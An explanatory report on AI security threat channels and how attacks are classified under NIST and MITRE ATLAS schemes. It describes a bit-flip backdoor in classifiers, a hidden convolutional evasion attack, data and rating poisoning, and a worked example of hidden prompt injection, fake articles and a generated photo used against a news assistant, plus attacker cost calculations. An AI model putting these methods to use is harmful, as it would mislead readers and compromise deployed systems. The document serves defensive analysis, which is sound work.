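Adding the pattern directly on the main processor would take 150,528 extra additions per picture, which might raise an alarm. The researchers avoided this with a property of convolution, the operation in which the first layer of many image classifiers slides small grids of weights over a picture. If F is such a grid and ∗ stands for convolution, then

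F ∗ (x + v) = F ∗ x + F ∗ v

The accelerator can therefore process the rows of the picture and the pattern side by side and reach the same total. This doubles the work in the first layer, but the increase is hard to notice because the accelerator's workload already varies from picture to picture.

The pattern changed the labels of 84% to 91% of 50,000 photographs, depending on which of four classifiers was used. These rates include photographs that the classifier had mislabeled without the pattern. Random noise of similar strength barely affected accuracy.

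The evidence for the complete attack is weaker. Sadi and colleagues measured the error rates in ordinary software and simulated the chip separately. They used a script with full administrator rights to alter the program before it ran, and did not build a hardware Trojan. An attacker with such rights could change the answers directly. The method's main advantage is that the attacker needs to know only the model's task, not its weights.

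The attack looks like evasion because the model misreads an altered picture. It also looks like a change to the code, since a new function f′ with

f′(x; w) = f(x + v; w)

gives exactly the same answers. No test of the answers can show which description is right. Under NIST's scheme, the attack has the effect of an evasion attack, but it relies on access to the program or chip and not to the picture. In ATLAS, Evade AI Model covers the effect, and a Trojan would also need the hardware entry under AI Supply Chain Compromise.

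An attack's channel depends on what adds the pattern. A hidden circuit makes it a hardware attack, and malware makes it a software attack. The simulated attack used malware, so it was a software attack despite the paper's title. The distinction affects the repair, because reinstalling the program would remove malware but not a hidden circuit.

### A backdoor that nobody trained

The OneFlip attack plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping one bit of one weight in memory. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, and they write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. OneFlip requires control of the inputs, since the attacker has to show the model a trigger, but it needs no training data and happens while the model is running.

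Model poisoning is still the nearest NIST category, because the attacker changes the model's weights. But the timing doesn't match, and the taxonomy leaves out attacks on platforms, including the memory fault. MITRE's Poison AI Model technique is a better fit for the changed weights, since it includes direct manipulation of them, but the July 2026 release has no technique for the memory fault itself.

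This gap could mislead investigators. If the news company's staff worked from ATLAS alone, they might suspect a poisoned model and retrain it, which would not prevent another flip. Classifying the attack as hardware by channel and poisoning by technique suggests a better response, reloading the clean file and moving to a machine the attacker can't reach.

### Web pages that inform a model and later train it

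An article from the Pravda network can affect the news assistant when the search step fetches it, or later if a developer includes an archived copy in training data. The article is the same in both cases, so a scheme that classifies attacks by their material would put both in the same category.

Several MITRE techniques could apply to the search step, depending on where the attacker puts the text. Placing false data in a source that an agent's tool consults, such as a search index, is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the agent fetches a page from the attacker's own site, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning covers documents in an index that the system searches before answering.

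The Pravda articles are on the network's own sites, but an assistant usually finds them through a search index. Drive-by Compromise fits poorly because it covers pages with injected prompts or malicious code, and an ordinary propaganda article contains neither. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning fits better because it includes false information without instructions. The table has a question mark because this technique needs only one document, whereas a flood depends on many. The NIST index has no entry for false text without instructions, and indirect prompt injection is only the nearest label.

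The attack is easy to classify once a developer trains on the articles. It then counts as data poisoning under both schemes, and MITRE notes that the effect can outlast access to the data. The category changes because the developer used the articles for training, even if their author did nothing new.

Classifying the Pravda network's articles by the attacker's goal requires knowing whether the network meant to influence AI, and the evidence on that is disputed. The company can block the sites and retrain the model without settling that question.

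### Whether opinion belongs in AI security

Some specialists would leave opinion manipulation out of the table, and they have a good argument. Security protects a system's integrity, availability and confidentiality. When covert accounts try to turn a town against a data centre, the models there still give the same answers, stay online and leak no data. The campaign may be dishonest and harmful, but it is propaganda, which election authorities and social media companies already deal with. If changing people's minds about AI counted as an attack on AI, a truthful newspaper investigation that made readers cancel their AI subscriptions would count too.

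They can also argue that a separate category is unnecessary even when a campaign does reach a model. Organised accounts that rate answers dishonestly are supplying false training data, which security specialists already call data poisoning.

An AI system can be understood to include the people who use it. Kiribuchi and colleagues make user feedback part of their general picture of an AI system, and MITRE's July 2026 description of Training Data Poisoning covers manipulating feedback. Vassilev and colleagues say that in some contexts "system" can mean the organisation and society around the technology, which would include readers as well as raters.

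This reply works for attacks on ratings, because ratings change the model's weights, but it is much weaker for attacks on readers' beliefs. The remark about society explains how to read the document, and the index that follows lists no attack on people's beliefs. The nearest ATLAS entry, Societal Harm, describes a result rather than a method of attack. MITRE also groups it with harms that attackers cause by abusing their access to a victim's system, and the people behind the campaign against data centres had no such access. The Chinese framework and the 2018 report can include that campaign more easily because they start from risks to society.

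A practical test is whether a campaign changes anything that the model receives (x), learns from (D) or runs on (w or the code). Dishonest ratings do, and so do fake comments that the news assistant finds and quotes. The campaign against data centres does not. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions does, but it was made through the company's own software controls, and the possible harm was its effect on readers' opinions. ATLAS lists a technique for altering an agent's configuration, including its standing instructions.

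The test is harder to apply to sincere ratings. Suppose a campaign convinces 1,000 real users that the assistant's accurate answers about a bank are biased, and they vote those answers down in good faith. The organisers' influence has entered the system and may change the next model, but the company can't detect this by looking for fake accounts. The same ratings could also have come from users who reached that view on their own.

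One reason to treat opinion as a separate channel, even though NIST and MITRE would both classify the ratings as poisoning, is that the evidence of an attack is in how people came to hold their views, which inspecting the dataset will not reveal. The company's best protection is to use ratings to judge whether answers are clear and helpful, and to rely on checked sources for facts.

### One attack on the news assistant, step by step

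Most of the schemes work well for classifying a single action but poorly for a whole attack. Suppose someone has bet that a small bank's shares will fall, and wants the news assistant to report that the bank is insolvent.

The attackers begin by buying 20 web addresses and opening user accounts. MITRE lists both as techniques, called Domains and Establish Accounts. Nothing has reached the assistant yet, so NIST's taxonomy has no label for this step.

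Next they publish a false article on each site. Hardly anyone else has written about the bank's finances, so most of the pages the search step returns are false, which is information noise. On one of the pages they hide an instruction to leave out the bank's denial, which is indirect prompt injection. They also add a generated photograph of a queue outside the bank. ATLAS lists making such a picture as Generate Deepfakes.

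The assistant reports that the bank is in trouble, and some customers go to withdraw their savings. A real queue forms, and newspapers publish genuine photographs of it. The assistant's next answers can cite accurate reports from reliable sources and still spread the panic. Filters for false images and articles would not flag those reports, even though the attack led to them.

Finally, the attacker's accounts vote for the answers that described the bank as insolvent. If the company trains on those votes, the attack becomes data poisoning. Voting is probably the weakest step, because in experiments by Hillel and colleagues, dishonest ratings had much less effect on the model's factual claims when it answered in its own words.

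Someone who asked for the category of this attack could get any of four answers, depending on which step they looked at. A company that treats it as only one of them may also misjudge its defences. Suppose that the false articles alone would mislead the assistant on 60% of questions about the bank, that the hidden instruction alone would do so on 10%, and that the two work independently. Together they mislead it on

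1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 64%

of questions. A perfect filter for hidden instructions would bring that down only to 60%. If the company recorded the incident as prompt injection and installed the filter, it could report that it had fixed the problem while most of the attack still worked.

A more useful record would list the steps in order, with a technique and a repair for each. The company should remove the false sites from its search results first, because they are misleading readers now. It should also discard the ratings on the affected answers before it next retrains the model. Otherwise the model could keep the false claim after the sites are gone.

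## Which attacks have been used outside the laboratory

A catalogue of threats can list attacks that criminals use every day alongside attacks that have only worked in a university. In September 2025, MITRE began to mark the difference by giving each technique in its ATLAS catalogue one of three levels of evidence. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if security testers have made it work on a realistic AI system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. According to Cunningham and Dotter, visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by level.

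### How MITRE grades each channel

MITRE (2026) grades 68 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 release as realized, 92 as demonstrated and 18 as feasible. Many of the 68 are ordinary criminal steps, such as opening accounts or logging in with stolen passwords. The table shows the grades of the techniques most closely related to each channel.

| Threat channel | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
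|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Malware in model files; tampered AI software; flaws in public-facing applications | Rigged chat templates | None |
| Hidden instructions | Prompt injection by the user | Indirect prompt injection; changes to an assistant's memory | Manipulative replies from an agent's tool |
| Poisoned data and altered weights | Training data poisoning | Altered weights; poisoned datasets offered for download | None |
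| Hardware faults and leaks | None specific to hardware | None | Tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| False images | Deepfakes; inputs altered by hand | Inputs altered by calculation; stickers and disguises | None |
| Information noise | None | Denial of AI service; false documents in a search index | Chaff data; cost harvesting; false data in an agent's sources |
| Opinion | Training data poisoning, which covers feedback; societal harm | None | None |

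Software flaws have the strongest record and hardware the weakest. Rowhammer has no grade because ATLAS has no technique for memory faults.

A single incident is enough for the top grade, so the grades don't show how often attackers use a technique, whether it worked or how much damage it did. The broad entry for training data poisoning covers added samples, changed labels and manipulated feedback. It lists no incident, so its grade is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model. The narrower technique of altering a model's weights is still graded "demonstrated".

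Some grades are also too low. Rigged chat templates were graded "demonstrated" in July, and real attackers were using them by November. MITRE also grades planting false memories in an assistant as "demonstrated", although Microsoft found 31 companies attempting it. Deepfake-assisted phishing has the bottom grade, "feasible", although its entry describes "extensive" campaigns and cites a report of a scam that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The grades are therefore better evidence that an attack has been used than that it hasn't.

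### The cheapest attack that works

Three of the ATLAS techniques for altering an input rely on calculation, and none of them is rated above "demonstrated". The one that relies on manual trial and error is rated "realized". Researchers had predicted something like this several years earlier. At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) developed the remark into an argument. Gradients are the slopes from which attackers calculate adversarial examples.

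The argument is about money. An attacker wants a result, such as a stolen password, and doesn't care whether the method is clever. If a route costs c and works with probability p, and success is worth V, the expected profit is

pV − c

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone would make $100,000 if the news assistant called a bank insolvent. Publishing 20 false articles costs $2,000 and works half the time, for an expected profit of $48,000. A Rowhammer attack costs $60,000 in expert time and works one time in five, for an expected loss of $40,000. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, and that defenders should spend their money on the most likely attacks.

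"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from an adversarial example. It also examined data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been around for decades.

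That sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A well-calculated attack might make the detector confident that a phishing page was safe, and such a page would never have reached the researchers. The sample shows that simple tricks can make a modern detector unsure, but it can't rule out that attackers also used other methods.

The third case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, some of which use no machine learning. The first layers block attacks that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. Most academic attacks, by contrast, target a single model that answers every query.

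The study also covers a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was better by query count, the measure researchers usually use, but a criminal who pays for working hours might prefer the third-placed team's.

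Academic researchers had mostly ignored the cost of attacks. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues still call the papers' findings significant, and they concede in their presentation of the work that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers.

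*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders don't have the weights of such a system and can't normally query it. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. The paper considers it more practical to make small random changes without any knowledge of the model than to use gradients.

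*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but points out that they could instead try random changes to a file, keep the best one and repeat. Gradients make this search faster by showing where to look. A defender who dismisses adversarial examples because nobody computes gradients could therefore still be vulnerable to a patient attacker who can test each attempt.

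### What practitioners said about access

How much effort an attack takes depends on what the attacker can access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The questionnaire was anonymous, and many of its 43 questions were about who could access the data and models in the respondent's project. They compared the answers with what academic papers assume about six common attacks, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model stealing.

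All six attacks were possible in some real projects, but the papers often overestimated what attackers could do. Poisoning research assumed that attackers could alter an impractically large share of the training data, and research on black-box evasion and model stealing assumed that they could make too many queries. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its answers or gave them no access at all.

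The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole. They excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey covers AI that companies trained for their own use and does not cover prompt injection.

Two of its conclusions are now dated, and the first is about poisoning. Grosse and colleagues gave 1% of the training data as an example of too little access for most academic attacks, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, a far smaller share.

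In model stealing, an attacker collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them. MITRE now grades this attack as "realized", meaning it has been used outside the laboratory. Its catalogue describes commercial services that resell access to leading models and spread the traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes large copying campaigns hard to spot. Using thousands of accounts also makes per-account query limits less of an obstacle.

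*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study of US defence systems by the US research organisation RAND, reached a similar view to Apruzzese and colleagues. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI were less of a risk than academic papers implied, because they were hard to design and carry out and an enemy often had cheaper methods that worked better. The finding carries some weight because a hostile state can afford more than a criminal. But it covers only attacks that hide objects, and it predates the spread of assistants that read the open web.

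### What incidents since 2025 add

Most of the well-documented attacks since 2025 fit the cost argument. The following examples did not require a model to misread anything. Attackers compromised LiteLLM and uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face using stolen credentials, misleading names and ordinary malware. Criminals also steal companies' cloud passwords to use AI services at the victims' expense or resell the access. MITRE cites a case in which attackers stole private data through a poisoned tool for AI agents, and the headline of MITRE's source calls it the first of its kind found in real use.

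*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines phishing messages sent to five companies over ten months. All the messages had got past every security layer, and the companies learned of them only because recipients reported them. The researchers had to build their own analysis system to overcome cloaking, in which a website shows a harmless page to security scanners and the phishing page to victims. Attackers can use cloaking without knowing the detector's weights, because the detector never receives the phishing page.

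Hidden instructions have made a bigger difference. When Apruzzese and colleagues wrote, attacking a model through its input mostly meant altering numbers in a picture or file. Now anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection. Companies, malware authors and the people behind the rigged templates have all made recorded attempts, although there is much less evidence of how often they succeeded. Attackers still have reason to choose easy attacks, but an easy attack can now go through the model itself.

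### Attacks that nobody notices

An incident database can include only what somebody noticed, understood and reported. If attackers carried out N attacks and each had a chance d of becoming public, the chance that none did is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If 100 attacks had taken place and each had a 10% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports at all would be about 0.003%. If each had a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be 37%. An absence of reports is therefore strong evidence against attacks that are likely to be reported, but weak evidence against attacks that rarely are.

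A slight bias in the news assistant's weights would be very hard to notice, because the assistant would keep working and a reader who got a slanted answer about a bank would have nothing to compare it with. Crashes from Rowhammer are visible, though a company might blame them on a faulty card.

Attackers who want money usually have to cause an effect that someone notices. If a forged face gets past a bank's identity check, the bank eventually discovers that money is missing. But it may record the loss as fraud without learning how the attacker fooled the model. The study of phishing emails would similarly leave out any message that fooled both the filters and its recipient.

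Reports can't show how common attacks using altered weights or carefully changed images are, so companies would have to test for these directly. This uncertainty does not mean that calculated attacks are common.

### Targets that outsiders can reach only through their inputs

The cost argument applies only if an attacker has a choice of routes. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually can't get into its software, but can reach the road sign that its camera sees. Similarly, someone who wants to mislead the news assistant can publish pages on the open web for it to read. For these targets, attacking the input may be the cheapest option.

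An attack on an AI system's inputs doesn't have to be mathematical. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which works on human drivers too. Stickers with calculated patterns mostly failed to hide signs from commercial cars. On the web, an attacker can write an article, and the Pravda network publishes millions of them, whatever its purpose. Inputs deserve attention even where ordinary intrusion is generally easier, but that doesn't mean attackers will use gradients to manipulate them.

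Public weights are a better reason to expect calculated attacks. The phishing detector and Facebook's spam filter were closed systems, but with public weights like those the news company started from, an attacker can prepare an altered photograph without sending any suspicious queries. The main remaining obstacle is skill, and attacks require less and less of it. MITRE already grades the use of ready-made attack tools as "realized", while it still grades attackers developing their own adversarial attacks as "demonstrated".

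### How AI changes the cost

AI can write code, search for flaws and adapt known attacks, so it might make difficult attacks practical. The clearest effect so far is on ordinary software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

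The steady share sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400 exploited flaws

The same calculation gives about 700 for 2025. The figures cover all software and include flaws that defenders found. They don't show that AI caused the additional exploitation. About 98.6% of the flaws on record have no known exploitation, which suggests that finding flaws was not what limited most attackers.

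To use a flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit, a program that turns the flaw into access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. If models like this become widely available to attackers, the 1.4% could rise.

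Attackers already use AI in real intrusions. The October 2026 version of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS describes malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that used a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate its commands. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face carried out a whole intrusion, although they were being tested and not used by a criminal.

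AI probably makes cheap attacks cheaper before it makes difficult ones common. In the invented example, if AI cut the cost of the Rowhammer attack from $60,000 to $5,000, the expected profit would rise to $15,000, still well below the $48,000 from false articles. The hardware attack would become the better choice only if the news company got better at filtering. If false articles then worked one time in ten, their expected profit would fall to $8,000. Good defences against common attacks can therefore push determined attackers towards rare ones, and AI makes switching cheaper.

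### Comparing the seven channels

The table compares the channels by what an attacker needs, what the attack costs, how far it reaches and how likely someone is to notice. The entries for cost and detection are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either across all seven channels.

| Threat channel | Access needed | Cost | Reach of one attack | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
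| Software flaws | A download site, a stolen password or an exposed service | Low to moderate | Everyone who installs the file, or one company's servers | High for malware, lower for quiet theft |
| Hidden instructions | Any page, email or file the model reads | Very low | Everyone whose assistant reads it | Moderate, because the text can stay visible |
| Poisoned data and altered weights | A place in the training data, or a model people download | Low to publish, high to make reliable | Every user of the model | Low |
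| Hardware faults and leaks | A program on the same card, or a role in making the chip | High | Users of one machine, or buyers of the chip | High for crashes, low for leaks and Trojans |
| False images | An upload, a road sign or a social media post | Low for a fabrication, higher for a calculated change | Often one answer, but many people if a fabrication spreads | Moderate |
| Information noise | Websites, or an account that can send requests | Low to moderate | Everyone who asks about the subject | High for the network, low in any one answer |
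| Opinion | Many accounts, or control of an assistant | Moderate | A few readers, or all the assistant's users | Moderate, and high for clumsy campaigns |

Software flaws attract ordinary criminals most because the attack is cheap and stolen passwords are easy to sell. Hidden instructions are even cheaper, but attackers profit immediately only if the agent that reads them has the right permissions. An attacker who targets the news assistant also needs a way to profit from what readers believe.

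Altered weights can spread widely and are unlikely to be detected, which would suit a patient attacker such as a state. They are a poor choice for someone who needs quick results, because the attacker has to wait for a company to download the model and can't be sure the change will survive later training. With a hardware attack, the attacker can act at once but has to share a vulnerable card with the victim, and a successful attack usually affects a single machine.

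Some attacks are also easier to catch because they reach many users, as with the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Far fewer people would be looking for an attack on only the news company.
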